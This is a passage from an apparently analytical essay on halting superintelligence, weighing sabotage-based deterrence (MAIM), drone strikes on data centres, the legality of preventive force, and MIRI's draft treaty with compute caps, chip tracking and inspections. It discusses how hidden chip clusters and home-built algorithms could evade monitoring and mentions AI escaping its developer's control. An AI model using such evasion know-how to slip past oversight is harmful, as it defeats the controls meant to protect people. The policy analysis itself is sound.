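| Possible hidden sites | 0.50 | 0.15 | 7.5 | No |
| Four sites, any of which could finish the project | 0.50 | 0.13 | 6.5 | No |
| One visible site, doubtful red line | 0.15 | 0.60 | 8.9 | No |

In the second row, the attacker sees only a one-in-four chance that it has found every site, which cuts q to a quarter. In the third, it must disable all four sites, each with a 60% chance of success, so its chance of disabling them all is about 0.13 (0.6⁴). With three sites, the strike would still be barely worthwhile, at 10.8.

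The last row depends on false alarms. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies raise the alarm for 80% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would raise on average 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. Only about 30% of alarms would be correct, which lowers p from 0.5 to 0.15.

These invented numbers don't account for how frightened a government might be. If its leaders think the danger is extinction and set L at 1,000, a strike looks worthwhile in every row, including the one where seven alarms in ten are false. If they also fear nuclear retaliation and raise C to 100, the answers are the same as before. The answer in each row depends on the ratio of L to C, which leaders would have to estimate without experience of either catastrophe.

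Jason Ross Arnold examines these errors in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials even though they were watching China closely. Conversely, a stockpile of chips might be for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. The rule above has no term for that fear, and adding one would make both sides quicker to strike. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

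The red line may be impossible to locate. MIRI argues that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach a full recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't detect without inspections. MIRI thinks the only way around this is to threaten broader targets, which would be close to blackmail.

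Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and respond, though one critic they cite thinks it could take only days or weeks. The comparison with infrastructure is weaker than it looks, because a national blackout is rare and obvious, while companies try to automate a little more AI research every week.

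### Whether the threat would stop anyone

A government's willingness to strike may not deter its rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a project's owner loses about as much by stopping it as by having it sabotaged. Because the sabotage might fail, the owner has little reason to stop.

The rival faces a similar calculation. Let G be what it expects to gain by finishing, and K the damage it would suffer from successful sabotage beyond what it would give up by stopping. It carries on if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × K. If q, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is 0.6 and G is 100, it carries on unless K is at least 67. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten extra harm worth about two-thirds of what the rival expects to gain, which may be dominance over the world.

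MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. Sabotaging a rival's project is deterrence by denial, which strategists usually consider more stable than deterrence by punishment. But if sabotage only slows the rival, the attacker must turn to punishment and threaten other things the rival values, which is much more likely to end in war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even against a rival who refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. It might also fear losing control of its own AI, which would lower G. These benefits would not end the acute risk period. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

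The proposal also responds to two fears, that one country will dominate and that someone will build an AI nobody can control, which sometimes call for opposite actions. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a rival's model counts as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would make domination less likely, but it would also give a second government the means to build an uncontrollable AI.

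### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or hastened the effort to build one.

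Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged around 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Estimates of the delay to Iran's enrichment program range from almost nothing to about two years, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the two countries went to war with Iran again. By October 2026 they had prepared plans for another campaign, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key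 services* (2026).

An AI project might recover faster than a nuclear programme. If its computing power had been growing at the world's rate of 2.6-fold a year and deliveries continued at that pace, it would replace 11% of its chips in about six weeks and half of them in about five months. A state that wanted a longer delay would have to strike again. If the world needed five years, and each attack had a 60% chance of delaying the project by one year, the chance that all five attacks would succeed is only 8%. The attacker would also risk retaliation each time.

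Such delays are too short to resolve the danger from AI, but long enough to change who is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed American companies by six months would erase that lead, so a government could find it attractive simply as a way to win the race. A MIRI essay reports that in war games, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. In the small number of games its author had seen, neither hacking nor even missile strikes halted AI development.

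### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and soon afterwards a strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the attacks unprecedented. Fires and the water used to fight them added to the damage, and banking and food-delivery apps stopped working. In September Amazon said that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the Emirates have reportedly put their planned Stargate AI campus, originally set at ten square miles, under review.

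Ukraine did more damage in October, after Russia had struck Ukrainian data centres. According to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*, drones hit three sites belonging to the technology company Yandex between 8 and 11 October, one belonging to Sberbank on 14 October, and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Yandex lost three of its six data centres, having practised for the loss of one. Payments, taxis and online orders failed across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

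Most experts quoted by Hürriyet Daily News expect repairs to take months or years. Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy, were at the damaged sites. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity.

Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to prevent superintelligence, and Martin expects the strikes in Russia to have minimal effect on the global AI race. But the attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are easy to damage. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can disable one for a long time. The attacks provide much less evidence about whether the United States and China could stop each other's AI projects, because Ukraine was already at war with Russia, its drones could reach their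 targets, and Russian air defences were thin. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Recovery depended largely on what data and computers the victims had elsewhere. Amazon's customers could move to other regions, and Ukraine had stored critical data in allied countries. Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country, which left Yandex exposed. An AI developer with copies of its models and access to computers in several countries would be more like Amazon's customers than Yandex.

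These attacks give every owner a reason to disperse and fortify, which states should avoid under MAIM. Some defence analysts recommend doing both. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, spread out and defend their own so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out a conflict.

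The disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many uneven steps, none of which gives one country total dominance, and in that case sabotage would risk a war for little benefit. If a recursion produced a sudden leap, resilience would protect the project that most needed to be stopped, and it would do nothing about an AI that escaped its developer's control. But MAIM is fragile too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects learn to resist hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, which it calls dangerously unstable.

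### Whether preventive sabotage is legal

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence and say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing about AI development in general in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, conclude that China's AI work is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

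Many states and scholars accept anticipatory self-defence, but *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) explains that it requires virtual certainty about the time, place, author and fact of the coming attack. Preventive self-defence requires no such certainty and is far more controversial. A strike on a research project that might produce a dangerous AI would be preventive. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which Israel had justified on similar grounds. Senaratne and Mahingoda criticise the resulting "Begin Doctrine", named after the prime minister who ordered the raid, for turning a narrow exception into a broad licence for preventive force.

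Some campaigners want to change the rule by treaty. *Article XII*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft agreement against superintelligence, would have governments recognise that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. The agreement could settle the question among its signatories, but it could not remove the rights of a country that refused to sign.

Covert hacking is easier to defend legally than bombing. Corn and Jensen argue that some cyber sabotage, such as corrupting training data, would probably not amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention if it coerced another state on matters that state has the right to decide for itself. Governments disagree about what else the law forbids. Lawfare reports that Britain does not accept that breaching another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself.

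This creates a problem for MAIM, because deterrence works only if the rival knows what will provoke an attack and why. Secret sabotage meant only to slow a project might not violate the rule against intervention, but once a government announces that it will sabotage the project unless the rival stops, the coercion is hard to deny. If the government threatens a missile strike, the threat itself may be illegal. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful.

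Different rules apply once a war has begun. According to Just Security, a data centre becomes a lawful target if its present or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Past use for training a military AI is not enough. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. A laboratory training a superintelligence with no known military purpose would therefore be a protected civilian site.

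Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) says that under the dominant view, military use can make the entire building a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross says attackers must still weigh the harm to the civilian servers inside, while the United States and Israel do not treat those servers separately. The staff's status is also uncertain, since civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, as UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* notes.

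### A company that threatens its rivals

Critch imagines an AI laboratory making threats against its competitors that resemble MAIM, but a laboratory would be much weaker than a state. It has no army or territory, and the local police could enter its offices. To make the threat believable, it would have to demonstrate what its AI can do, which would give its own government a strong reason to seize the AI.

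A laboratory trying to end the acute risk period would also have to stop every rival project. Its competitors would be in several countries, some with government protection, offline backups and spare hardware, and the first attack would warn the others. A state practising MAIM might have one or two serious rivals, and could accept partial success while it negotiated. If the laboratory relied on AGI to overcome these obstacles, it would first have to align the AGI, whereas a government can use the hackers and aircraft it already has.

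Christiano's warning that existing states would see such a laboratory as a threat is consistent with MAIM, under which states should sabotage bids for dominance. A private group that could shut down AI projects anywhere would be making that kind of bid.

A company has an even weaker legal case than a state for attacking a rival AI project. A state can argue that it is defending its citizens, though people in third countries never agreed to bear the risk of its war. A company has no equivalent claim, because the UN Charter's right of self-defence belongs to states. Hacking a competitor and threatening to destroy it would be crimes in most countries. The company's government must not knowingly let it attack other states from its territory, and if the government directed the attack, it would legally count as the government's own.

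## A treaty that halts superintelligence and is enforced by states

Unlike MAIM, a treaty could give governments a legal basis for stopping dangerous projects, at least in the countries that signed it, and could allow inspectors to examine those projects. The most detailed proposal comes from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

### From an AI-enabled act to a ban

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* in March 2023, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Nuclear-armed countries would have to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs elsewhere.

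A reader commenting on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader saw this as the kind of extreme conclusion naive utilitarians reach when they trust their estimates of harms and benefits too much. Yudkowsky has since stressed that he means lawful force by states, which any country can foresee and avoid by complying, and that he opposes violence by individuals. This addresses concerns about vigilantes but doesn't resolve the reader's objection to strikes by governments.

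MIRI as an organisation changed course in the same year. Its 2024 strategy update explains that until then it had much more hope in solutions that relied on an aligned AI, because a worldwide halt would so obviously be difficult to negotiate and enforce. It then came to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, describes a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

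MIRI had given up on the last of Yudkowsky's six steps, in which the first developers align their AGI well enough for one job. It therefore had to reconsider step 5, the claim that people cannot stop later developers unaided, though it is not confident that people can. Bourgon writes that such policy work seems very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knows of seems even less likely to. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but manageable could accept all his reasoning about politics and still rank the plans differently.

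Some of the people closest to the decision doubted it. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and that technical work on safety standards would influence regulators and laboratories more than philosophical arguments to the public would. A reader of the update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was intractable. If so, MIRI may have abandoned step 6 too early, though a halt would also give such researchers more time.

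Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, says that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It also warns that its authors are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

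In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the full text of a treaty in fifteen articles, with commentary. An earlier draft moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

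### What the agreement would limit

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a director-general would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change a limit for up to thirty days.

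The main limits apply to training, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
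| Training on a small scale | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together or linked in a network | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The ban would start at less training compute than developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. They would restrict only further training and would not recall existing models, since anyone can keep a copy of a model that its developer has released. This would roughly freeze AI at the level it has reached when the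 agreement takes effect.

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

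Controlling the supply of advanced chips looks feasible because few companies are involved in making them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate a treaty. But Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

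### A data centre with 128 chips

A start-up could have bought 128 H100s for about $4 million in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed with low-precision arithmetic, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. The start-up's cluster is eight times as large, so it would reach 10²² FLOP in about 22 hours, 10²³ in nine days and 10²⁴ in three months.

The company would have to declare the cluster. It would probably also have to move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, because the agreement would gather small clusters into a manageable number of places. The company would still own the chips and could rent them out to run existing chatbots. It could train a small model overnight without asking anyone, but a two-day run would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. It could not fine-tune an older model for two weeks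 at full speed, or train a new one for four months. Splitting the cluster into eight sets of 16 chips to escape the rules would itself violate the agreement.

Inspectors would have to monitor the largest sites continuously, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. If a dangerous model needed a thousand times as much computation, the same site would take about four months to train it, long enough for other countries to respond. But nobody knows the true multiple, which could be as low as ten or as high as a million.

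### Limits on running AI as well as training it

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would go further by putting hard caps on the computing power used to run an AI as well as the power used to train it, to keep the AI from becoming too capable or too fast. Governments would enforce the caps partly by law and partly through security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Countries could begin with such rules at home, whereas MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China acting together.

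Scher and colleagues proposed few limits on running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once an AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use too, which would be harder and more invasive.

That condition is now much closer. AISI told the British government in November 2026 that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Scher and colleagues' July 2026 conference version still describes the agreement as technically sufficient if states adopted it today. That claim is doubtful without a limit on running AI, because the 16 H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory,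 enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

### Stopping research

A ban that covered only chips would gradually stop working. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a model that now needs a thousand times the ban's limit would fall within it in a little over six years. A single discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

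The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on making or designing better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest could continue under government supervision. The ban on assisting prohibited research would cover funding, teaching and publishing. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

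American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. As a backstop, monitored training runs would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

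Restrictions on this scale have some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. Countries have also tried paying scientists to avoid dangerous work. For example, a centre founded in 1994 found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons researchers.

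Limits on algorithm research are probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Building a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, but an AI researcher can work out a better algorithm at home and test it on a few unmonitored chips. The length of the halt depends on how well states can enforce these limits.

### Finding chips and watching them

Inspectors would begin with sales records, which chip makers already keep, and compare them with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a secret site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

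If a country hid 1,000 H100s and ran them at the speed in the start-up example, they would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but need 32 years to do a thousand times as much training. If algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, the 32 years would shrink to less than five months. The agreement can therefore work even if some chips stay hidden, as long as the research ban holds.

A location check can help show that a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in Singapore, for example, but a slow reply doesn't prove that someone has smuggled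 it to China.

The American chip maker Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software of this kind, which customers may choose to install. In May of that year, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. China reacted with suspicion, and in July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The following week its security chief, David Reber, argued publicly against putting any kill switches in chips, because hackers and hostile states could use them.

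The objection is sound, although Nvidia has a commercial reason to make it. An off switch in every chip would be among the most valuable targets in the world for a hacker. A treaty could at least remove American control, the feature that China finds most alarming. Scher and colleagues mention mutual switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Their draft requires neither, although the technical body could use remote shutdown as one of its monitoring tools. They cite a 2024 think-tank report, which estimated that hardware secure enough against a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since.

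Until such hardware exists, inspectors would have to check in person whether chips were running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a chatbot does, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow the chatbot to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

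A country that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, must approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, makes inspections harder to block, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

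The veto is the most serious flaw in the agreement's system of checks, because the two countries that could refuse checks are the ones most capable of building a superintelligence. Satellites, spies and whistleblowers would have to make up for it. The agreement would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and require other members to offer them asylum.

### Those who sign and those who refuse

Countries that sign would accept inspections and limits in return for assurance about their rivals and continued access to AI chips. This is coercion, but they would have agreed to it. The Executive Council could amend the agreement by itself and bind every member, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the countries that ratify it. A small country that joined MIRI's agreement would therefore be accepting whatever rules the United States and China later agreed on.

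Leaving the treaty would also be difficult. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of what North Korea did when it left the NPT and then tested nuclear weapons. The drawback is that the treaty would bind a country's future governments far more tightly than most treaties do.

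A country that refused to sign would face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and perhaps eventually force. The agreement would let any member take "Protective Actions", including hacking, chip seizures and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. Its purpose cannot be to take territory or change a regime. The acting country must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate.

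The definitions make this power very broad, because any unauthorised AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence. Members could therefore consider a country that never signed the treaty a lawful target if it trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, though it would be hard to call a strike on such an ordinary project proportionate.

The moral argument for using force against countries that refuse is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. A country that builds one imposes a risk on people who have not consented to it, as does a country that bombs a data centre. This argument can justify stopping the project if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but it does not establish that Washington and Beijing should be the judges. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former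 enemies have formed against a common threat. A government outside it might see two superpowers reserving a technology for themselves, although they would also be giving up the right to develop it further. Broad membership or a vote in the UN Security Council would give the coalition a much stronger claim to act for everyone.

If the United States or China cheated, the Executive Council could do nothing without the cheater's vote. The other country would have to sabotage the project on its own, much as under MAIM. The agreement would still improve on MAIM. In the simple model of when a strike is worthwhile, inspections would reduce false alarms, chip registers would make an attacker more likely to know about every site, and gathering chips into fewer places would make them easier to disable. The threat of sabotage would be more credible, and leaders would be less likely to carry it out by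 mistake.

### How long a ban could hold

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. They think states should prepare for a halt of decades if the rest of the world is included. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a long record of success, broad agreement on methods that work for superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project in which to use them.

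Unlike melting the world's chips, the agreement would be easy to reverse, which is also a weakness. Because the hardware would remain in place, several countries could resume training within days if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and factories, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that keeping today's AI services was worth the extra risk, and that the Executive Council could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling.

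In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could ban glass, metal and batteries. Among billions of people, some would want to destroy a city, and even occasional successes would be enough to ruin civilisation.

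Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Today the police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make states solve their most serious common problems, and people's motives vary widely. If a sufficiently destructive technology became easy to use, the remedy might be preventive policing so thorough that nobody could secretly prepare an attack. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while computers analyse the recordings and alert human officers.

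MIRI's agreement avoids mass surveillance as long as building a superintelligence requires thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can monitor data centres instead of homes. If better algorithms made a home computer sufficient, monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that it would be morally undesirable to try. They defend the research ban partly as a way to prevent such algorithms from being developed. People who dislike both research bans and mass surveillance therefore have to hope that superintelligence always needs a lot of hardware, or that alignment researchers succeed first.

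One objection to Bostrom's remedy is that it might itself cause a catastrophe. A government that could see everything could crush all opposition, perhaps permanently, and Bostrom acknowledges that building such a system carries this risk even if nobody intends to abuse it. The surveillance would also target the wrong people, because the governments running the cameras are far more able than private citizens to build a superintelligence in secret. And Bostrom argues only that the system might be necessary if a cheap and devastating technology appeared, which is no reason to build it before there is good evidence that one is coming.

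Critics could raise a milder version of the first objection against MIRI's agreement, which would track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to an uncontrolled race, but it is less help in judging whether a system that tracked chips but not people might be nearly as effective.

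### What nuclear inspections have achieved

The closest model for the technical body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals that reveal tampering. It applies the safeguards of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

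The agency has been much better at monitoring what countries declare than at finding what they hide. Its inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s without discovering the country's secret enrichment programme. In North Korea and Iran, intelligence from member states helped expose undeclared work. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, because humanity can survive a tenth nuclear state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. If that is true, a single failure of a treaty on superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Chips are easier to trace than uranium in one way, since they come from a handful of factories, but their use is harder to monitor. Inspectors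 can seal a container of plutonium and check later that no one has used it. Chips are useful only when they are running, and their owner can switch them from lawful to forbidden work in minutes.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to sign their agreement soon. They outlined a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, continues with secure communication channels and confidential disclosures, and only then moves to negotiating a ban. In 2026 the United States and China took some early steps of this kind. Axios reported that in September, after the two governments met, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race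 has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details.

It is hard to know how much weight to give that remark. In September Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The Associated Press reported that he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That month he convened technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. By then the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, though the heads of Nvidia and Meta were not.

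In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rivals built ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation (ITWeb, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). At a summit in Barbados in November, he called on member states to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight. But his term expires at the end of the year (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*), so his successor would have to see the plan through.

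British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always control AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would require that people can tell when an AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

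The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but American participation is uncertain. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts that the United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, which covered AI. None of Burnham's four parts would limit the size of a training run or give anyone the power to stop one. Independent checks and incident reports could still be useful groundwork, since a later treaty would need inspectors whom several governments already trusted.

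Time is the larger obstacle. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the leaders' summit that could adopt the compact will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation, even though both governments already agreed that the weapons were dangerous.

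## Changing minds through demonstrations and mass persuasion

No treaty or law will stop a dangerous project unless enough officials and voters believe that AI is dangerous. One way to convince them is to show them what AI can do, or how it goes wrong. Another is to have AI argue the case with millions of people, openly or in secret. Neither method requires AGI, and the aim of both is for people to stop the dangerous projects themselves.

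### Critch's alternative to force

Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that a company with AGI need not use it against its competitors. The company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. These outsiders can then help regulate AI.

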